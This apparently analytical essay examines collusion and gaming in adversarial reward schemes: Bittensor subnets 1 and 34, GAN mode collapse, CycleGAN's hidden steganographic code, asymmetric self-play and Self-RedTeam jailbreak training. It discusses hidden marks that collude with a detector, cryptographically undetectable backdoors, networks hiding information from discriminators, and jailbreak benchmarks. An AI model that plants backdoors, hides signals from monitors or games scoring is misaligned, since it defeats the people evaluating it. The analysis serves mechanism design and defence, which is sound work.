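A validator sets a task, such as a question to research. A fair coin decides whether a random miner or a validator writes the answer. *N* miners then see the answer and guess which it was. Each correct guesser earns 1/*N* of a point, and the generator (whoever wrote the answer) earns 1/*N* for each guesser who was wrong. If *c* guessers are right, the points add up to

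$$\frac{c}{N}+\left(1-\frac{c}{N}\right)=1.$$

If three of five guessers are right, the guessers earn 0.6 between them and the generator earns 0.4. A miner who writes an answer is the attacker, since it earns points by passing off its work as a validator's, and the guessers are the defenders. Every miner plays both roles at different times, and its pay depends on its combined points from both.

When a validator wrote the answer, the chain burns the generator's points and pays miners that much less. If guessers are right with probability *p*, the chain burns (1 − *p*)/2 of a point per round on average, or 20% of the total at *p* = 0.6. Quinque and colleagues want miners to lose money whenever a validator fools them, so that they keep improving as guessers.

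*Generative Adversarial Mining* calls the game strictly zero-sum. This is true when a miner writes the answer, because each guesser then wins 1/*N* from that miner or loses 1/*N* to them. In a validator's round, however, a guesser who is wrong loses 1/*N* and no other miner gains it. Miners as a group can therefore earn more if fewer of their points are burned, which gives them a reason to collude.

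### Why staging gains nothing

Suppose one owner controls both the generator and one of the guessers. The owner can tell the guesser where the answer came from, or have it guess wrong on purpose. The owner gets 1/*N* either way, through the guesser in the first case and the generator in the second.

The invoice scheme doesn't work here because the payer never pays for both sides of the same contest. If pay is proportional to points, a point is also worth the same in either role, unlike in Build It, Break It, Fix It.

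### What members learn from each other

A coalition can still share information about answers its members did not write. Suppose half the miners belong to it. Over 200 rounds, validators write about 100 of the answers, members 50 and outsiders 50. Members can recognize the coalition's 50. Of the remaining 150, two thirds came from a validator, so a member who sees an unfamiliar answer should lean toward guessing "validator". If the coalition contains a fraction *k* of all miners, the probability that a validator wrote an unfamiliar answer is 1/(2 − *k*).

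Quinque and colleagues then combine this probability with each miner's own classifier, which is right with probability *p* no matter who wrote the answer. At *p* = 0.6, the 150 unfamiliar answers divide as follows.

| Source | Classifier says "validator" | Classifier says "miner" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Validator | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Outside miner | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 70 | 150 |

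The classifier is right for 60 of the 80 answers it labels "validator" (75%) and 30 of the 70 it labels "miner" (43%), which matches the paper's formulas. The paper then weights these figures by the two sources' shares of the answers, two thirds and one third, to get an overall accuracy of 64%. But the 75% applies to the 80 answers that the classifier labeled "validator", not to the 100 that validators wrote. With the correct weights, 80/150 and 70/150, the accuracy is 90/150, or 60%, the same as before anyone colluded.

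The same thing happens for any *p* and *k*:

$$\frac{1-k+kp}{2-k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-k+kp}+\frac{1-kp}{2-k}\cdot\frac{p(1-k)}{1-kp}=p.$$

The first factor in each product is how often the classifier gives that verdict, and the second is how often the verdict is right. Members who keep following their classifiers gain nothing from the shared information.

Members can do better by calling every unfamiliar answer a validator's, because the classifier's "miner" verdicts on these answers are wrong more often than right in this example. They are then right 100 times out of 150, or 67%. This beats the classifier only when *p* is below 1/(2 − *k*), so the coalition must contain a fraction of the miners greater than 2 − 1/*p*. That is over a third of them at *p* = 0.6, about 57% at 0.7, and three quarters at 0.8.

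### Earnings inside and outside the coalition

The earnings below are recalculated from the paper's scoring rules and do not appear in the paper itself. They assume that members guess using their best available strategy. The unit is one point per round divided by the number of miners, so a miner would earn 1.00 if miners shared every point equally and none were burned.

At *p* = 0.6 without collusion, a miner earns 0.60 as a guesser. Miners write half of the answers and fool 40% of guessers, which adds 0.20 for a total of 0.80.

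Now suppose half the miners collude. A member guesses correctly whenever a member or a validator wrote the answer, which is three quarters of the time, so it earns 0.75 as a guesser. As a generator it earns 0.10, less than before, because members recognize its answers and it can fool only outsiders. Its total is 0.85. An outsider still earns 0.60 as a guesser, but members take all its answers for a validator's, so it earns 0.35 as a generator and 0.95 in total.

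| Classifier accuracy *p* | Everyone honest | Coalition member (*k* = 0.5) | Outsider (*k* = 0.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The members' gain comes from points that the chain would otherwise have burned. Outsiders gain more because they benefit from the members' mistakes without making any new ones. Quinque and colleagues also say that outsiders consistently do better than members. This central comparison mostly holds when the error in the formula is corrected, although the corrected figures show only that outsiders do at least as well as members.

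The general reason is that a member's lead over an outsider is the average of the member's accuracy on validators' answers and accuracy on outsiders' answers, minus *p*. A member who attributes every answer to a validator scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, an average of 50%. Knowing that no member wrote an answer makes it more likely that a validator did, but it doesn't help distinguish validators' answers from outsiders'. Unless members have other information, their average cannot exceed *p*.

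The last row of the table may understate the incentive to collude, because it assumes that the classifier is equally reliable on every answer. Real classifiers are more confident about some answers than others. Suppose that half of the answers are easy and always classified correctly, while the rest have *p* = 0.6. Average accuracy is still 0.8, but members can follow their classifiers on the easy answers and guess "validator" on the hard ones. They then earn 0.925 and outsiders earn 0.975, so collusion is slightly profitable at an accuracy where the simpler model rules it out.

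A coalition also makes points a less accurate measure of skill. Quinque and colleagues calculate that with 256 miners and 100 guessers per answer, the correlation between points and skill should exceed 0.9 once each miner has written one answer. Their calculation assumes that everyone plays honestly. In the second row of the table, two equally skilled miners earn different amounts, 0.85 and 0.95, only because one joined the coalition and the other didn't.

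### Separate people and a single owner

If the members are separate people, each has a reason to leave. A member who leaves a large coalition at *p* = 0.6 raises its earnings from 0.85 to about 0.95, provided the rest keep colluding. A member who stays and lies, hiding its own answers while using what the others share, earns even more: 0.75 as a guesser and 0.35 as a generator, or 1.10 in total. The paper assumes that members have verified that none of them wrote an answer, but it is hard to prove to strangers that you didn't write something.

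From this, Quinque and colleagues conclude that "the game does not permit stable cabals", even if every participant is willing to collude. This conclusion is too strong. When *p* is high enough that collusion makes no difference, nobody gains by leaving a coalition, although such a coalition is harmless. At *p* = 0.5, members and outsiders earn the same, and both earn more than they would if everyone were honest. A coalition just large enough to profit can also be stable, because the scheme stops working if one member leaves. With 256 miners and *p* = 0.6, such a coalition needs 86 members, who would earn only about 0.1% more than by playing honestly.

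Repeated play could keep a larger group colluding. If the remaining members respond to a departure by returning to honest play, everyone's payoff falls to 0.80 per round. The member who left gains 0.10 per round until the others notice and loses 0.05 per round afterward. If they take 100 rounds to notice, a member does better by staying if they expect the coalition would otherwise last more than 200 rounds after that. However, one liar among 128 members would be hard to spot, so the paper's conclusion that collusion is unstable is still a reasonable guess for groups of strangers.

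The argument that coalitions are unstable does not apply to Sybil identities, where one owner runs many accounts. An owner of half the accounts earns 0.80 per account by playing honestly and 0.85 by sharing information among them, about 6% more. Outsiders earn 0.95, but the owner can't get that by making its accounts ignore one another, because everyone would then earn 0.80. Sharing takes almost no effort, since each account only has to look up whether another account wrote the answer.

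The owner does risk losing places on the subnet, because collusion makes the owner's accounts score below their rivals, and miners who score poorly can be removed. Whether that risk outweighs a 6% gain depends on how often new miners arrive and how much it costs to register again.

The payer loses more than the extra 6%, because collusion also weakens the incentive to write convincing answers. A member earns half as much from writing them as before, since half of the guessers already know who wrote them. Someone who owned every account would earn the full 1.00 per account for answers of any quality.

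### Burning compared with a fixed pot

Instead of burning validators' points, a subnet could pay miners the whole pot in proportion to the points they earned. Quinque and colleagues warn that this would let a coalition profit by holding down outsiders' scores, even at some cost to its own. The recalculation does not bear this out. These are the shares that half of the miners would receive at *p* = 0.6, depending on how they treat unfamiliar answers:

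| How members guess | Member's points | Outsider's points | Coalition's share of a fixed pot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follow the classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Always "validator" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 47% |
| Always "miner" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 46% |

The coalition cannot get more than its fair half. The same is true at other values of *p* and *k*, since members never earn more points than outsiders unless they have another source of information. So in this model the single owner's gain comes from burning, and a fixed pot would remove that gain.

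In the earlier examples, burning made staging less profitable because colluders lost part of every payment to the burn. Here the chain burns points only when miners guess wrong about a validator's answer, and colluders avoid some of those mistakes. Whether burning deters collusion or rewards it therefore depends on whether colluders can avoid the burn.

A subnet may still have good reason to burn. Under a fixed pot, miners as a group would earn the same however badly they guessed, so they could all stop trying. With burning, honest miners' combined pay rises from 80% of the pot at *p* = 0.6 to 90% at *p* = 0.8.

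### A validator who leaks the labels

Quinque and colleagues treat validators as "trusted oracles". If a validator told the coalition which answers came from its members, they would no longer have to guess. At *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.5, a member would earn the full 1.00 as a guesser and 0.10 as a generator, for a total of 1.10. Outsiders' earnings would fall to 0.70, because members could identify outsiders' answers too.

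With leaked labels, a member who leaves the coalition drops from 1.10 points to about 0.70, so even strangers have a reason to stay together. The coalition gains 0.15 of a point per round over honest play, so it could offer validators up to 15% of the subnet's full miner pay for the labels and still break even. A single leaking validator would be worth less because the design picks validators at random. If there were ten validators, one leaker would expose about a tenth of the rounds.

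The leaker would lose nothing, because the chain burns a validator's points anyway. It could also report every guess accurately, so Yuma Consensus would have no disagreement to penalize. Members could deliberately miss some guesses to avoid a suspiciously perfect record. If the total reward were fixed, the coalition would gain less, but its share would still rise from 50% to 61%.

No one seems to have reported such a leak, or any coalition, in the game Macrocosmos ran. But the possibility of a leak undercuts the design's main attraction, because validators who no longer have to judge quality must instead keep a secret that miners would pay for.

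### The trial on subnet 1

Macrocosmos introduced a first version on March 27, 2025, and a fuller one, Apex 3.0, on August 14, according to its list of posts, *Language Models*. It presented the first version partly as a response to exploits, arguing that complicated scoring rules are easier to abuse.

In the later version, validators had about three minutes to answer a prompt and miners had 20 seconds. Validators could use the extra time to search the web, run code and call other models. This advantage was deliberate, because GAN-style games stall when nobody can tell a fake from the original. Giving validators more resources keeps a gap for miners to close.

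Macrocosmos' *Apex deep researcher* reports that guessers outperformed generators by a wide margin, while miners' answers grew steadily more similar to validators' and nearly reached parity. It gives no data on collusion. The wide margin suggests that *p* was fairly high, so a coalition would have needed a large share of the miners to profit. But the better miners become at imitating validators, the lower *p* gets and the fewer accounts a coalition needs. At *p* = 0.55, 18% of the miners would be enough. The validators' extra time therefore also protects against collusion, a benefit the paper does not mention. (Similarity between texts is not the same as guessing accuracy, so these results can't show how close the subnet came to that point.)

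The trial seems to have ended before the paper came out. According to The TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos Launches Apex, The New AI Competition Arena on Bittensor’s SN1*, subnet 1 launched a contest on December 3, 2025, to compress the large tables of numbers that AI models use, with the whole reward going to the best solution. The paper, dated January 12, 2026, describes the game on subnet 1 as a successful deployment. The TAO Daily's *Apex (Bittensor’s Subnet 1) Shows a New Path for Decentralized AI Evaluation* repeated the claim that the game resists collusion and said it was already live on subnet 1.

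Macrocosmos' documentation no longer describes the paper's mechanism. *Subnet 1 Incentive Mechanism* says that every competition on the subnet is winner-takes-all, and *Subnet 1 Apex* lists current tasks such as controlling a simulated robot gripper. Miners submit code or models, which the subnet runs and scores automatically. Macrocosmos doesn't seem to have explained whether collusion played any part in the change. It also doesn't seem to have published a corrected version of the paper or the follow-up it promised on a system that would collect miners' models as well as their answers. The paper's other deployment, BitMind's subnet 34, pays generators and detectors under different rules.

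The old game would not have been safe with winner-takes-all pay. An owner with half of the accounts could have had all its guessers lose on purpose to one generator. At *p* = 0.6, that generator would have earned 0.95 against 0.80 for an honest rival, and the points the owner's other accounts gave up would not have reduced the owner's pay.

The new contests have no guessers to collude with, but Macrocosmos still burns emissions, now to push miners to keep improving. It burns more of a winning solution's reward the longer that solution goes unbeaten. If a small improvement is enough to reset the burn, a miner with one large improvement could release it in several steps, perhaps from different accounts, and collect more than by submitting it all at once.

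## BitMind's deepfake subnet: paying generators and detectors at once

In Generative Adversarial Mining, the miner who writes an answer and the miners who judge it compete for the same points. BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, instead pays the two sides separately on Bittensor's subnet 34. Some miners earn money for synthetic images and videos that fool detectors, and others for detectors that catch them. One person who runs both a generator and a detector can therefore profit twice. BitMind anticipated this and made miners hand over their detectors for testing. That blocks the simplest form of collusion, but a generator can still leave a hidden mark in its images that a colluding miner's detector is built to recognize.

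### How each side earns its reward

A validator sends a generative miner a prompt. *How BitMind's Self-Evolving Detection System Works* (Miyachi, 2026) gives the example of a realistic video of a person in a Mario Kart T-shirt. The miner's server makes and returns the video, and the validator checks that it fits the description. According to the documentation BitMind publishes with its code, valid media earns a base reward times a multiplier for fooling detectors. The reward for fooling them comes later, because the detectors have to see the media first.

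Miners on the other side submit detectors, which BitMind runs on cloud servers. The test mixes public datasets, a private collection and fresh media from the generators. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, a paper from BitMind itself, give each detector's score as

$$s = \left(M^{1.2} \cdot B^{1.8}\right)^{1/3}.$$

*M* comes from the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the detector's classifications match the correct labels. *B* comes from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the detector's estimated probability that an image is fake and the correct answer (1 for a fake, 0 for a real image). BitMind rescales both so that higher is better. Giving a real photo a 95% probability of being fake adds 0.90 to the sum of squared gaps, while giving it 55% adds only 0.30. The formula gives *B* more weight than *M*. With *M* = 0.9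 and *B* = 0.8, the score is about 0.84.

Images, video and audio have separate competitions. In each round, the best detector in a competition takes the whole reward, and BitMind bases the product it sells on that detector.

### Why the two rewards add up

BitMind's documentation doesn't specify the multiplier, so the figures in this example are made up. Suppose the multiplier is 1 plus the share of detectors fooled, ten detectors see each image, and one person owns a generator and one of the ten detectors.

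| Detectors that catch the owner's fake | Generator's reward | Owner's detector |
|---|---:|---|
| All ten | 1.0 | Gains no lead |
| None | 2.0 | Gains no lead |
| All except the owner's | 1.1 | Falls behind nine rivals |
| Only the owner's | 1.9 | Gains on nine rivals |

An owner of both a generator and a detector does best when the generator makes a fake that fools every detector but their own. The generator loses 0.1 when that detector catches the fake, but the detector may win the entire reward for images. Under zero-sum scoring, the owner would have no reason to care whether their detector caught it. Since miners share a fixed pot, the owner's extra income comes largely from other miners. BitMind also loses if it builds its product on a detector that won for the wrong reason.

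Winner-takes-all pay also creates an opening for collusion. A detector in fifth place earns nothing, so its owner loses nothing if it calls the owner's own fakes real. The trailing builder in Build It, Break It, Fix It was in a similar position. If the owner ran three of the ten detectors, each of the owner's fakes would fool at least 30% of the detectors. BitMind makes this harder by rewarding generators for fooling top detectors, screening out weak detectors with an entrance exam and comparing models to find copies. The owner would therefore need three distinct detectors that all rank near the top.

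### Submitted models instead of live servers

Subnet 34 originally had miners run their detectors on their own servers. If BitMind had added paid generators to that design, someone who owned both a generator and a detector could have kept a database of every image their generator made. When a validator sent one of those images to their detector, the server could have looked it up instead of analyzing it.

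BitMind's *GAS* (2024) explains that BitMind introduced paid generators and model submission together to be sure it was testing a real classifier and not "a vector database lookup in disguise." A submitted detector runs in isolation, so it cannot query its owner's server to find out which images are already known.

The date on that post, November 12, 2024, is almost certainly wrong. BitMind (2025) announced the new design on August 15, 2025, and described paid generators as "coming soon", but the post describes them as part of the working system. The post also mentions image metadata checks as future work, and Miyachi describes these as in use in January 2026. The post therefore probably dates from late 2025.

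According to the post's summary, miners can submit both detectors and generators without running live servers. The later documentation requires miners to submit only their detectors. Generators still run on their owners' machines, so an owner can change a generator's output after BitMind has received the matching detector.

Even with isolation, the owner can also train a detector on their own images before BitMind publishes them. If the test then includes those images, the detector will have already trained on them. Miyachi and Uys avoid this problem in their evaluation by testing a frozen detector on media made after its training ended. Applying the same rule to miners' detectors would prevent them from memorizing test images, but it would not stop a generator from marking new ones.

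### Marks hidden in the images

A generator could add a faint pattern that people don't notice, and its owner could train a detector to treat that pattern as proof of a fake. The detector would need no database or outside connection, because the signal would be in the image itself. It could still classify other images competently. The pattern would also help with calibration, since the detector could correctly give every marked image a probability of being fake close to 1.

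This resembles the invoice scheme, with the mark in place of the odd character in the supplier's name. The difference is that the mark does not make a fake more convincing. It gives the owner's detector an advantage only on images that rival detectors would have missed anyway, so the owner still has to produce good fakes.

An owner may not need a mark if the generator is unusual enough. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's image detector on 21 generators and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. The AUC was at least 0.999 for 18 generators but only 0.856 for one called Hourglass. They suspect that the detector relies partly on traces left by a decoding step that many image generators share and Hourglass lacks, though they caution that some other generators without this step were easy to detect. Someone with a private generator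 of this sort could train a detector on its output and identify its images more reliably than rivals could.

BitMind would get more for its money in that case than from a deliberate mark, because an unfamiliar generator exposes a real weakness in other detectors, and they can learn from its images later. Training on marked images teaches them only to recognize the mark. But the two cases could look the same from the scores alone.

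### What inspecting a detector can reveal

BitMind has the submitted models, but examining a model can fail to reveal a hidden mark, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They considered a customer who hires someone to train a classifier. The trainer secretly builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with the right key change the classifier's verdict on an input by altering the input slightly.

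One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. A customer who can only run the classifier on test inputs has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from an honest version, so a detector built this way would pass however many ordinary images BitMind tested it on. Someone who can read the classifier's full description may still notice the part that checks signatures.

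Their other construction also withstands that kind of inspection. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one under standard cryptographic assumptions, even with access to the complete model and its training data. But the proof covers only certain simple models that depend on randomly chosen features. The detectors on subnet 34 are mostly much larger networks adapted from existing ones, and a backdoor in one of those may not be equally hard to find. Still, BitMind cannot treat a clean inspection as proof that a detector has no backdoor.

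The customer in that paper may never see an input that triggers the backdoor, but a dual owner on subnet 34 earns nothing from a mark until marked images appear in BitMind's test. BitMind can record which account made each image and how every detector classified it. If one detector keeps catching one account's fakes while all the others miss them, BitMind can investigate that pair. The pattern wouldn't prove collusion, because an honest miner may have trained on the same public generator that the other account uses. Running the detector again on slightly blurred images could help, since blurring would remove a fragile mark, but it would also remove some of the faint traces that honest detectors use.

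### Public data and other miners' images

GAS-Station, the public collection of miners' media, makes a simple mark less useful over time because everything in it is synthetic and anyone can train on it. Once rivals' detectors learn to recognize the mark, the owner's detector loses its advantage and the owner's generator stops fooling them. The owner can switch to a new mark, but then has to submit a new detector too. New data arrives weekly, so a mark that rivals can learn from examples may not last long, though one that depends on a secret key could last longer.

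The validators' other checks do less to stop marks. A prompt check compares an image's content with the request, and a faint pattern would hardly affect the result. Validators also check C2PA metadata, a signed record of where a file came from. Miyachi presents this mainly as a defense against miners who send low-quality media or real media. Sending real media is a serious threat because every accurate detector would label a real photograph as real and appear to have been fooled.

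Editing a signed file normally invalidates the signature, so a strict C2PA check would also make it harder to add a mark afterward. Miyachi and Uys call the checks strict, but they also say that images in the public collection carry C2PA metadata only "where available" and that some miners did not disclose how they made their images. A valid signature also cannot show that an owner chose an image for innocent reasons.

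The best protection against collusion is probably that most test images come from sources other than the colluding generator. Miyachi and Uys describe a collection of 50,399 images from 78 generative miners over ten weeks, so the average miner supplied 1.3% of them. One miner's share would be even smaller in a test that also includes public datasets and a private collection.

How much an owner could gain depends on how often rivals miss the owner's fakes. Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's own detectors from April 2026 on media that miners made more than two months later. The image detector missed 7.7% of the fakes and the video detector missed 20%. Suppose that rivals miss the owner's fakes at these rates, that miners' media makes up a fifth of the test, and that the score works like plain accuracy. The owner would then need the following shares of miners' media to gain a lead of 0.01:

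| Owner's fakes that rivals miss | Share of miners' media needed |
|---:|---:|
| 7.7% (images) | 65% |
| 20% (videos) | 25% |
| 100% | 5% |

With ordinary images, a mark is therefore unlikely to produce a lead of 0.01. Video looks more vulnerable, and an unusual generator that nobody else can detect would be the most useful. With one, an owner would need about as many images as four average miners supply. BitMind argues that generating media takes so much work that it discourages people from running several accounts. But the published images average only about 65 per miner per week, which doesn't seem like much of an obstacle, although miners may have made many more that failed the checks.

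The private collection is only a partial safeguard. Miyachi says it draws on suspicious media that users upload through BitMind's app or browser extension. Unless BitMind screens these uploads for links to miners, an owner could upload marked images there too.

### Releasing improvements in steps

A lead of 0.01 matters because of the rule for replacing a winning detector. In BitMind's *GAS* post, a challenger has to beat a threshold that starts high and falls over about a week. If the new leader scores *S* after improving on the previous best by Δ, the threshold after *x* scoring periods is

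$$T(x)=\max\left(S+0.01,\ (S+b)e^{-kx}\right), \qquad b=\min(0.05,\ 2.5\Delta).$$

In BitMind's example settings, a leader who scores 0.87 after a gain of 0.01 gets a temporary boost of 0.025, so a challenger must beat 0.895 at first and 0.88 after a week. The value of *k* is set so that the threshold reaches its floor after 140 periods.

This could reward a miner for holding back part of an improvement, because each new lead restarts the protection. A gain larger than 0.02 also earns no more of a boost than a gain of 0.02. Suppose the best score is 0.86 and a miner has a detector that scores 0.90. The miner can submit it at once, which sets the threshold at 0.95. Or the miner can submit a weakened version that scores 0.88, wait 5.2 days until the threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.90, and then submit the full version. This also sets the threshold at 0.95, but 5.2 days later.

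Whether the delay pays depends on when a better rival appears. If the rival's detector scores 0.92, it takes the lead on these days:

| Rival finishes its detector | Miner released everything at once | Miner released in two steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Day 2 | Day 5.2 | Day 2 |
| Day 6 | Day 6 | Day 10.4 |

Holding back costs the miner 3.2 days of pay in the first case and gains 4.4 days in the second, so the miner is betting that no strong rival will appear this week. Without any rival, releasing the improvement in small steps gains nothing, since the leader collects the full reward either way. Miners have more reason to hold back under Macrocosmos' burn rule on subnet 1, where small steps may increase their pay even without a rival. On both subnets, holding back delays the payer's access to an improvement the miner has already made.

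BitMind may no longer use this threshold. Miyachi and Uys confirm that BitMind still used winner-takes-all in July 2026, but they don't mention a decaying threshold. Without one, a miner would gain no extra protection by releasing an improvement in steps, but hidden marks would become more dangerous because even a tiny lead would win the whole reward. The threshold therefore offers some protection against hidden marks, a benefit that BitMind does not mention.

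### Reported abuse

BitMind has reported a different kind of abuse on subnet 34. It says that under the old design, miners coordinated denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests until it stops responding, and monopolized the subnet's limited places. Miners now submit their detectors, so there are no detector servers to attack, but generators still run on servers, and a miner could try to knock a rival's offline.

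There seems to be no published case of a generator and a detector colluding on subnet 34, through a hidden mark or otherwise. BitMind's detectors have also improved. The November 2025 version had an AUC of 0.842 on a fixed set of images from generators not used in its training, and the April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.902 on the same set. This improvement is only weak evidence of honest competition, because BitMind retrains and extends the winning detectors before using them, which could make up for a winner that had gained its place through collusion. A table of how often each miner's detector caught each miner's fakes would be much better evidence, but BitMind does not appear to have published one.

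## GANs and self-play: when trained opponents stop competing

On BitMind's subnet, a hidden mark would appear only if an owner put it there to make money. Neural networks trained together can reach a similar arrangement without anyone planning it, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, including easy attacks and narrow defenses if those score well.

### Mode collapse and cycling in GANs

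Suppose a GAN is learning to imitate handwritten digits. Its discriminator rates each image separately, so a thousand convincing 3s fool it as often as a thousand convincing images of different digits. If 3s are the easiest to fake, training can push the generator toward producing only 3s. Researchers call this mode collapse, and "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, describes the risk.

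The discriminator soon adapts. Suppose it sees equal numbers of real and fake images, every fake is a 3, and a tenth of the real images are 3s. There are then ten fake 3s for every real one, so it learns to give any 3 only a 9% chance of being real. It still classifies 7s as real, so the generator switches to 7s and the discriminator adapts again. Each switch works like an easy attack and each correction like a matching patch. This can go on indefinitely without the generator learning to produce all ten digits.

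The game *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* is a simple model of this chase. One player adjusts *x* to make *f* smaller, and the other adjusts *y* to make it larger. At (0, 0) neither can gain by moving alone, so a sensible training method ought to end there. If both players take gradient steps of size *η* at the same moment, the rule is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Starting from (1, 0) with *η* = 0.1, the first three steps are:

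| Step | *x* | *y* | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 | 1.010 |
| 3 | 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.97 | 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.299 | 1.015 |

The squared distance from (0, 0) grows by a factor of 1 + *η*² at every step, so the players spiral outward. A full lap takes about 63 steps and leaves them 37% farther from the solution. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. If the players take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, they keep circling but stop drifting outward.

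Over one lap, *xy* averages close to zero, its value at (0, 0). Someone who saw only the average scores could therefore mistake the circling for an evenly matched contest that had settled down.

### A hidden code between two networks

The two networks in a GAN are opponents. CycleGAN, a system that converts images from one style to another, also contains two networks that are partners. In one version, network *F* turns aerial photographs into maps and network *G* turns maps back into photographs. Discriminators check that the results look realistic. A further part of the score penalizes both partners for whatever gets lost in a round trip:

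$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert+\lVert F(G(y))-y\rVert,$$

where *x* is a photograph and *y* a map.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and noticed that photographs converted to maps and back kept details the maps did not appear to contain. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid gray, yet the dots reappeared in exactly the same places. An ordinary map could not have held that information, since many different photographs fit the same map. *F* had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint pattern, which *G* used to reconstruct the photograph.

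Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to a map ruined the reconstruction, and so did saving the map as a JPEG. Smooth changes to the map that a person would notice had little effect. In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* drew both trees.

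The code could develop because the two networks shared a reward. Both lost points when the dots failed to return, so training improved the hiding and the reading together. If *G* had earned points for failing to recover the photograph, training would not have pushed it to learn the code. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make *G* draw a photograph the experimenters had chosen. Chu and colleagues took this as a sign that *G* was cooperating. The discriminators did not prevent the code from developing because they checked only whether a map looked like a map.

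A mark that a BitMind miner hid on purpose would work much the same way. The networks' designers, though, had wanted the visible map to carry the information, and their score didn't measure whether it did. They had also asked for a perfect reconstruction from an image that normally leaves out most of the details, which is impossible. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the maps a fourth channel for the extra information, so that the networks would not need to hide it.

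### Paying one agent to set tasks for another

In asymmetric self-play, one agent sets tasks and another tries to solve them. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace the approach partly to a 2017 paper by Sukhbaatar and coauthors. In that design, an agent called Alice acts in a simulated world for a while and then stops. A second agent, Bob, has to undo what Alice did or repeat it from the same starting point. If Alice takes *t*<sub>A</sub> steps and Bob takes *t*<sub>B</sub>, they earn

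$$R_A=\gamma\max(0,\,t_B-t_A),\qquad R_B=-\gamma t_B,$$

where *γ* is a scaling constant.

With *γ* = 1, a task that takes Alice 5 steps and Bob 20 gives Alice a reward of 15 and Bob a reward of −20. Once Bob can do it in 5 steps, Alice gets no reward for it and has to find another task. The rule favors tasks that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob. It also keeps Alice from setting impossible tasks, at least where Bob only has to repeat them, because Alice has just done each one.

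Adding the two rewards gives −*γ* min(*t*<sub>A</sub>, *t*<sub>B</sub>). The highest possible total is zero, which the pair reaches when Alice stops immediately and leaves Bob nothing to do. Training both agents on the sum would encourage this. Separate rewards prevent it because Alice gets more reward for setting tasks that take Bob effort, but they don't reward variety. If Bob forgets one task while practicing another, Alice can keep alternating between the two. She is rewarded after every switch and Bob's score recovers each time, but neither agent explores anything new.

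PAIRED, which Dennis and coauthors introduced in 2020, uses three networks. One designs environments such as mazes, and two solvers, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The designer and the antagonist both earn the protagonist's regret, which in practice is the antagonist's best result over several attempts minus the protagonist's average:

$$\text{regret}=\max U_{\text{antagonist}}-\operatorname{mean}U_{\text{protagonist}}.$$

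The protagonist gets more reward by shrinking the gap between its score and the antagonist's. The designer gets no reward for a maze that both solvers always finish or one that nobody can finish. It is rewarded for mazes that the antagonist can already solve and the protagonist can't, which are sensible mazes for the protagonist to practice on.

The gap can also come from luck. Suppose a maze has two identical doors, with the exit behind one of them at random, and each solver gets four attempts. The antagonist succeeds at least once about 94% of the time, while the protagonist averages 50%. The designer and the antagonist then earn a regret of about 0.44, even though neither solver can learn anything from the maze. But if the antagonist is no better than the protagonist at mazes that require skill, the regret on those mazes is close to zero however the designer builds them, so the designer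 gets no guidance toward better ones.

### One language model in both roles

Researchers now use similar reward rules to train language models to resist harmful requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender with the same weights. As attacker, it rewrites plain requests to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests. A separate classifier then labels each request and answer.

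The defender's game score is

$$g=\pm r_{\text{harm}}\pm r_{\text{refusal}}.$$

The first term is positive if the answer is harmless. The second is positive if the defender refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. The attacker's game score is −*g*. Each role also earns or loses a format reward *f*, which depends on whether it kept its private reasoning separate from its answer, and the attacker earns or loses *v* for preserving the original request's intent. The full rewards are

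$$R_D=g+f_D,\qquad R_A=-g+f_A+v.$$

The attack and defense rewards add up to *f*<sub>D</sub> + *f*<sub>A</sub> + *v*, whichever role wins. A model trained only to maximize the total would therefore gain nothing from a stronger attack or a better defense. The roles still compete because training uses the attack reward to adjust the model's attacks and the defense reward to adjust its answers. Liu and colleagues found it critical to standardize these rewards separately for each role.

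They also prove a safety guarantee, assuming that a plain refusal always scores zero. The defender can then refuse everything to average zero, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, which scores below zero, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. Every answer at equilibrium is therefore safe, according to the model that assigns the scores. But the proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and in the *xy* game gradient steps never reach one.

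In practice, training made attacks less successful but did not stop them all. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, it cut the success rate of disguised requests in the WildJailbreak test set from 86.4% to 48.9%. The success rate of PAIR, a method that keeps refining its attack, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%.

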